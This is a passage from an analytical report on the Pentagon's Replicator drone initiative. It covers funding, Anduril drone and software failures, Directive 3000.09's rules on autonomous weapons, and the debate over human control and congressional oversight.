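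The $53.6 billion is also a misleading guide to DAWG's size. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that it covers "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. In October 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) broke the sum down into $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for countering them, $13.5 billion for logistics in contested areas, $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy and $4.3 billion for institutional systems and staff. Hegseth was then still asking for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation. This is probably much the same money, because the budget request relied on reconciliation, although Oliverio treats the two as separate. The House Appropriations Committee included $1 billion for DAWG in its 2027 defense bill, which matches the part of the request outside reconciliation.

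It is less clear what DAWG has bought. At an April 2026 briefing, Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called it a "pathfinder" that was testing companies' products and control software and giving the companies live feedback. He named no purchases in Breaking Defense's account of the briefing. DefenseScoop (2026) described officials as "tight-lipped" about the group's progress.

DAWG's place in the Pentagon also became less certain in 2026. In July Hegseth ordered that a single portfolio manager be created for uncrewed systems and defenses against them (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The new office took authority from the military services, according to Scanlon (2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). Hicks had left the buying to the services.

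In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he wants to establish by October 2027 if Congress passes the necessary legislation. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that DIU's director would help lead the preparations, but the announcement left DAWG's future role unclear. Hegseth also named Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, as a co-director of a separate project to identify the technologies the military will need, which Anduril hopes to supply.

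The Pentagon's largest disclosed drone purchases now come from another effort, the Drone Dominance Program, which buys small one-way attack drones after competitive trials called Gauntlets. The first Gauntlet led to orders for about 30,000 drones. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department planned to buy about 60,000 after the second. In December 2025, the Army announced $1 billion for about 340,000 drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each, less than a hundredth of Replicator's likely average of $330,000. These cheaper drones are much more limited. The longest distance reported from the second Gauntlet was 15 km, far too short to cross the Taiwan Strait, so they could help troops already ashore but could not do the job of an Altius or a Barracuda.

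### Anduril's failures, case by case

Most of the public evidence about failures of Anduril's products comes from two November 2025 investigations: Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* and The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’*.

| Date | Incident | Did the Pentagon choose the product for Replicator? | Did Replicator buy the units involved? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
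| From 2022 | Russian jamming disrupted Ghost drones in Ukraine | No, but it later chose the redesigned Ghost-X | No | Reuters |
| 2024 | Ukraine's security service reportedly stopped using Altius | Yes, the Altius-600 | Almost certainly not | The Wall Street Journal |
| January 2025 | A Ghost crashed near soldiers at Hohenfels, Germany | Yes, if it was a Ghost-X | Unknown | Reuters |
| May 2025 | Drone boats running Lattice stopped during a Navy exercise | Yes for Lattice for Mission Autonomy; unknown for the boats | Unknown | The Wall Street Journal |
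| November 2025 | Two Altius drones crashed in tests at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida | Yes, the Altius-600 | Probably not | Reuters |

Anduril sent about 40 of its original Ghost drones to Ukraine early in the war. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the drones struggled against Russian electronic warfare, which frustrated Ukrainian soldiers. One source with direct knowledge said the company had misjudged how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could throw a drone off its planned route. Anduril spokesperson Shannon Prior replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time. The company redesigned the drone as the Ghost-X and delivered it to the front in December 2023, where Prior said it "proved that the lessons learned earlier in the year were addressed".

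**Altius in Ukraine.** About 100 Altius drones went to Ukraine in 2023, two sources told Reuters, well before Hicks approved the second batch of Replicator systems. The Journal reported that the security service gave up on them, but it was not the only Ukrainian user. In March 2025 Britain announced a £30 million contract to send more. The British defense ministry, which had arranged the purchase and so was not neutral, told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy had received them and "expressed their satisfaction". Luckey has said that Altius drones destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment on the drones' performance. Western drones played a small part overall. A Ukrainian deputy prime minister said that 96 percent of the million drones Ukraine sent to the front in 2024 were Ukrainian-made.

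A video from a US Army exercise at Hohenfels showed a Ghost spinning out of control and crash-landing near soldiers. Reuters verified the location and reported that the exercise included the Ghost-X. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. A spokesperson for the 10th Mountain Division, which took part, praised the Ghost-X's performance in hot, cold and high-altitude conditions, but said units had found room for improvement, particularly in managing battery power in extreme cold. The brigade in Allen's story had Ghost-Xs from Replicator, but Allen did not name the brigade, so it is impossible to say whether the drone that crashed was one of them.

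During an exercise, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when more than a dozen rejected their commands and automatically idled, leaving them adrift and a hazard to other vessels. Crews towed boats to shore until nine the next morning. In a follow-up report that the Journal saw, four sailors accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and checked. The Navy told the Journal that it had handled the exercise safely.

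This incident is the most relevant to Replicator because DIU had hired Anduril to help direct many uncrewed vehicles at once. It may have been part of that work. Kumar said at Brookings that the department was testing its control software in increasingly complex trials and "blowing up some boats", though she did not mention this exercise.

In a test at Eglin Air Force Base, a military aircraft released an Altius drone to see whether it could fly and carry out surveillance, but the drone nosedived 8,000 feet (2.4 km) into the ground. A second Altius spiraled down in a separate test there soon afterwards. Reuters based both accounts on an Air Force test summary, and Air Force Special Operations Command confirmed that the demonstration took place. The Marines, not the Air Force, bought Altius drones under Replicator, so these drones probably came from another contract.

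Prior called the cases "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests. After Reuters contacted the company, Anduril published a blog post describing problems with Altius, Ghost and Lattice. It called failures "an essential and unavoidable part of the development process". Anduril also said that it runs thousands of tests a year and that an Altius flew again two days after a fix, according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that the company attributed the stories to competitors. An Air Force test summary and a Navy report are strong evidence no matter who passed them on, though competitors may well have had a motive to talk.

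### Fast learning or premature use?

At the Brookings event, David Berger, a former head of the Marine Corps, argued for giving troops "a 60% solution" quickly and letting them find out what works. William Hartung, a critic of military spending at the Quincy Institute, told Responsible Statecraft that Replicator's delays were "totally predictable" and that the more important question was whether the Pentagon could test new technology adequately.

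Anduril is right that a company developing cheap drones should expect to crash some. Prior said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. The Altius-600 has a listed endurance of four hours, so that is at least 500 flights. Two crashes in 500 flights would be a low rate for a drone in development. But Reuters could not determine how many other flights had failed, so nobody outside the company and its customers can calculate the real rate.

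The purpose of a test also matters. Engineers can learn a drone's limits when it crashes in a test meant to exceed them. At Eglin, the Air Force was checking whether an Altius could fly and do surveillance after an air launch. Crews had first launched the type from aircraft years earlier, and Anduril was describing it as ready for battle. Unless the test involved a new launcher or configuration, this looks more like a reliability problem than a test of the drone's limits. On the day of the demonstration, the Pentagon announced another Altius purchase worth up to $50 million, but the contract was for "testing, training and supportability", so it does not prove that the Pentagon thought the drone was ready.

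Who bears the risk also matters. A crash on an empty range costs money, but soldiers were nearby at Hohenfels, and the idle boats endangered other vessels. The sailors' complaint is more serious than a crash because they said the company's own staff had given bad guidance, and Berger's approach depends on troops knowing which 40 percent is missing.

A company can develop aircraft quickly and still pause flights after a failure. Defense One's *General Atomics pauses drone wingman flight tests after crash* (2026) reported that the company paused all flight tests and opened an investigation after one of its prototype drone wingmen crashed after takeoff in April 2026. A full pause makes more sense for a wingman drone than for an Altius, which is much smaller. Fixing a small drone within days could be responsible if someone then checks that the fault is gone.

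Ghost is the strongest case for Anduril's method. The company used what it learned from a failure in combat to redesign the drone, then won the Army as a customer. The Army ordered more in April 2026, and it presumably knows how its existing Ghost-Xs perform, so the repeat order is modest evidence that they work well enough, though no other company bid for it. The public evidence that the Barracuda is reliable is still mostly Anduril's own count of successful flights, since the Air Force's September certification covered only the missile's open architecture.

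Repeated trials under similar conditions, scored by the government, would provide better evidence. The Drone Dominance Program publishes some results of this kind. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 percent of drones reached 10 km. In the second, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 km, and operators flew 1,858 sorties in total. Different entrants and conditions may explain some of the improvement, but buyers can see that a weakness in one round had largely disappeared by the next. Anduril is not among the companies that Harper lists in the second Gauntlet.

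## Who decides when these weapons strike, and who checked the program?

Pentagon policy makes commanders and operators responsible for how they use armed drones, but it does not require a person to approve every target. The policy is Directive 3000.09, which Hicks signed in January 2023, seven months before she announced Replicator. It allows the military to build weapons that choose their own targets, usually only if senior officials approve them first. The Pentagon will not say whether any Replicator weapon needed that approval, though the Anduril drones it has confirmed probably did not.

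### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. Weapons with a supervisor who can stop an attack also count as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected, but it can still find and track possible targets, determine when to fire and steer itself to the target.

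A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. So an operator who sends a drone after three tanks seen on a certain road has selected the targets, while one who tells it to hit any T-72 it finds has left the selection to the drone.

Both kinds of weapons must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", which the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic criticized. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

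Other requirements are firmer. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. The armed services must test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and lawyers must review it. The testing rules apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, so they covered Replicator despite its faster buying process. They also apply to prototypes once troops use them in operations.

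Three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that trained operators can switch functions off. Substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or targets require a new review.

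Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by hitting objects, such as incoming missiles
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles by hitting objects
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

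The exemption for defending bases would cover many of the counter-drone systems that Replicator 2 exists to buy.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks, but the testing and legal requirements still apply. Hicks held this power while she ran Replicator. Grady, who led its steering group with her, was a reviewer and could request a waiver. The two people most responsible for Replicator's speed therefore also had a say in the main check on autonomy, though there is no public sign that they used the waiver.

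Congress has since tightened the rule on waivers by requiring the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of issuing one. The notice must include the Pentagon's reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on 5 June 2026 that the directive be updated by 3 September and reviewed every year after that. It is unclear whether Hegseth has issued the update. The 2023 text applied while the Pentagon was choosing Replicator's systems.

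### Three cases

| Case | Category | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| An unarmed Ghost-X scouts for a company | Outside the directive | No |
| An Altius attacks a target its operator picked | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| A drone team loses contact and divides up targets its operator had already selected | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| A drone team loses contact, then finds and attacks new targets | Autonomous | Yes, unless waived |

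The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. A Ghost-X could therefore find a vehicle, label it as a missile launcher and pass its position to an armed drone, and the directive would cover only the armed drone. If the label is wrong and the operator has no other view of the target, the mistake originated in a drone the directive does not cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. This would bring Lattice under closer scrutiny when it directs armed vehicles, regardless of which drone carried the camera.

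The Altius is harder to classify because its category depends on how its owners intend to use it. Just Security reports that Altius drones running Lattice can recognize and track targets by themselves, and that Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", meaning a supervisor who can intervene. That would make the Altius an autonomous weapon. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision to attack or abort. If used that way, the Altius is semi-autonomous and doesn't need senior review.

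The exemption no longer applies if the drone also has a mode intended to choose targets. A software update could add such a mode without visibly changing the aircraft, and the Altius would then be a modified weapon that needs review. Commanders also need specific approval to use an exempt weapon autonomously.

Suppose an operator selects four missile launchers and orders six drones to destroy them, and then the enemy jams the radio link. The software can decide which drone attacks which launcher and when, because a person has already chosen all four targets. If the order was instead to search a coast and destroy any launcher found there, the software is selecting the targets. None of the exemptions covers that mission, because it is an attack and nobody can supervise it.

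Just Security describes a case between these two. A brigade sends a swarm against a formation of tanks that a surveillance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide. Just Security is unsure whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If the drones had tracked the same tanks throughout, there would be a good argument that the operator's selection still held. If they only look for tanks of the same type nearby, they are choosing targets by type, which the definition of a target group rules out. A semi-autonomous team in that position should break off, since it can't ask for new instructions.

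### Has any Replicator weapon had a senior review?

A month after Replicator's announcement, the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. An official had also declined to discuss individual weapons at a briefing in January 2023, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo a review, which the publication noted could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for one or that the Pentagon had granted waivers.

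Even if no Anduril drone had a senior review, that would not mean anyone evaded the rules. The rules do not cover Ghost-X, and they exempt the Altius if operators use it as Anduril's chief executive described. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise did not count a loitering munition as autonomous if a person had designated its target. Of the confirmed Anduril products, Lattice for Mission Autonomy is the most likely to raise the question of whether a review is required, because DIU wanted it for teams that must keep working under electronic attack. The answer depends on what the software is allowed to do with armed vehicles after the link fails, which neither DIU nor Anduril has disclosed.

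The Pentagon could publish the number of reviews, exemptions and waivers without naming any weapons. Because it doesn't, outsiders can't tell whether the policy works or officials rarely apply it.

### The argument over human control

*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that Hicks, when she signed the directive, presented it as a way to lead in safety as well as in new weapons. In June 2026 a defense official went further, telling NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That misdescribes the policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision that Pentagon policy never used the phrase "human in the loop", and the revised directive does not use it either. The official may still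 be right about practice. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has not directly denied deploying one.

Christian Brose, Anduril's president and chief strategy officer, described the policy more accurately in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2026), *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*. Asked whether the military may build lethal autonomous weapons, he answered, "You're not not allowed to do that." He rejected both a ban and the view that the United States must remove people from decisions because its enemies will. He argued that existing laws and military doctrine can govern these weapons as they governed earlier ones, and that armed forces are cautious because a malfunction can kill their own troops.

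Brose would apply a far stricter standard to a machine sent out to hunt than to one that shoots down missiles faster than a person can react. The directive's exemptions make a similar distinction. He could also imagine commanders delegating more to machines inside a declared war zone, after warning ships and aircraft to stay away. That makes sense in open sea, but it would protect civilians much less on an inhabited coast, where people may have no way to leave.

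He also argued that a weapons maker should not veto particular uses of its products, that elected leaders should decide, and that a company that distrusts them should stay out of defense work. This approach relies entirely on government checks, which matters for Replicator because the public can see so few of them.

Palmer Luckey has argued more bluntly in public talks and interviews that weapons have picked their own targets for decades, and that there is nothing morally superior about a land mine that can't tell a school bus from a tank. He is right about the history. Just Security gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, which could find and attack radars by itself in the early 1990s. But a land mine is a poor comparison for an Altius that picks its own targets. It would be better to compare it with an Altius whose operator approves the target, which is how Anduril has said the weapon works.

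Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch objects on principle, saying in August 2023 that letting sensors decide to take a life means "stepping over a moral line by outsourcing killing to machines", the Arms Control Association reported. Supporters can reply that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon is still responsible for it. That reply is convincing when the commander can predict what the weapon will attack, but weaker for the scattered tanks, where Just Security thought it unclear whether anyone could hold the commander who had approved the original target responsible for an unlawful strike.

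Critics can also point out that a promise of human control would be hardest to keep in a war with China, which Replicator was designed for, because China would try to jam the drones' communications. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons argued in War on the Rocks that jamming in Ukraine had shown why AI-enabled weapons were necessary. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia has already responded to jamming with the V2U, a drone that can select and attack targets without a radio link.

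A drone that loses contact with its operator does not have to be free to choose its own targets. Engineers can program it to attack only targets selected earlier, or to turn back. Brose suggested keeping a human pilot physically close to robotic aircraft so that they can communicate despite jamming, which he called necessary for ethical use. Each of these options has a military drawback. If drones turn back whenever they lose contact, an enemy can protect a target by jamming them, so commanders in a losing battle would be under strong pressure to loosen the rule.

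Replicator's economics depend on having far fewer than a dozen people per drone, but someone who supervises too many drones can't judge each attack properly. If one operator oversaw 100 armed drones and each found a possible target every ten minutes, a request would arrive every six seconds on average. Douthat raised a similar worry with Brose, that the person could become a "rubber stamp" whom nobody expects to overrule the machine. Brose replied that it depends on the context.

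With loitering munitions, many decisions can wait. An Altius can circle for hours while an operator studies the picture, and software can hold back requests when the operator is busy. Waiting works against a parked launcher but not against one that is about to drive into a tunnel. The military can measure in exercises how many drones one person can safely supervise, and the directive requires it to train operators and test their controls.

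**The threshold for war.** Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes killing easier, "which means it's easier for you to go to war". Cheap drones add to this concern because a leader who loses only machines faces less opposition at home. Brose responds by appealing to deterrence, and measures Anduril's success by whether a war over Taiwan is avoided. Both effects are plausible. Drones that help Taiwan resist an invasion may make that war less likely but also make a small raid elsewhere more tempting. Deterrence is therefore a stronger argument for supplying Taiwan than for cheap autonomous weapons in general.

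Gallego was also worried about the update that Trump had ordered. The order calls for rigorous testing and for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that an update that weakened safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might trigger such accidents to turn host countries against American bases. He asked whether DAWG, Replicator's successor, had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. About a week later, he told NOTUS he had received no reply.

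Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less concerned because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write the central role of human decisions into law. A Senate defense bill would do part of this and require reports on incidents with autonomous weapons. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

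### Who checked the program?

The members of Congress who had complained about the lack of detail asked the Pentagon to brief them on Replicator's systems, their capabilities and how it planned to use them. As late as January 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Pentagon was reportedly providing those briefings. Officials said the secrecy was for operational security. Hicks had said the department would reveal details "at a time and place and manner of our choosing".

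The Pentagon has a sound reason to hide quantities, locations and the weaknesses of particular drones from China, which could use that information to plan against them. But Congress has secure rooms for classified material, so secrecy toward China can't justify leaving the responsible committees uninformed. It also doesn't explain why the Pentagon has withheld a final total cost after the deadline, since China could learn little about any single weapon from one combined figure.

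The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, opened an inquiry on 29 July 2024. It was meant to determine how effectively the services and DIU had selected systems that met Indo-Pacific Command's needs, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2024). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon IG moves to assess high-stakes Replicator initiative* reported that the office began the work on its own initiative and could widen it later. Hicks's spokesman promised full cooperation.

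The Congressional Research Service still described the evaluation as ongoing in January 2026, 18 months after it began and five months after Replicator's deadline. Any findings would therefore have come too late to change which systems the Pentagon bought for the first round. The announced question was only whether the drones suited the Pacific, with no mention of autonomy or safety.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, could have reviewed Replicator from outside the Pentagon, but in January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed such a review as something Congress could order. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's independent test office sets testing standards for all such weapons, but it approves test plans only for major programs and others designated for its oversight. Replicator spread its money over many smaller purchases,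 so much of the testing probably fell to the services buying the drones.

Officials did catch some serious problems. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* reported that DIU paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, another Replicator software supplier, after a glitch caused drone boats to collide in a 2025 test. The same article described an Army memo about a communications project outside Replicator, led by Anduril, Palantir and others. The memo called the project "very high risk" and warned that the Army could not see what the system's users were doing.

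### Did faster approval remove checks or only waiting?

The parallel approvals mostly reduced waiting. The same offices still had to agree on what the military needed, and a joint call can expose a disagreement sooner than a series of memos. But having fewer written records makes it harder for an inspector general to reconstruct why one drone was chosen over another.

Testing is different because decisions that depend on it have to wait for the results. A service can plan training while tests are under way, but if it orders hundreds of drones before the tests finish, it may have to repair every one of them. The directive keeps this order by requiring one senior review before development and another before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons don't go through either review, so the service's own testing was the safeguard for most of Replicator's known drones.

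It is unclear from Replicator's record whether that testing was enough. The unreliability of some systems could reflect either weak testing or a deliberate choice to let units find the faults. The Pentagon could resolve much of the question by disclosing whether each system completed realistic testing before its first bulk order.
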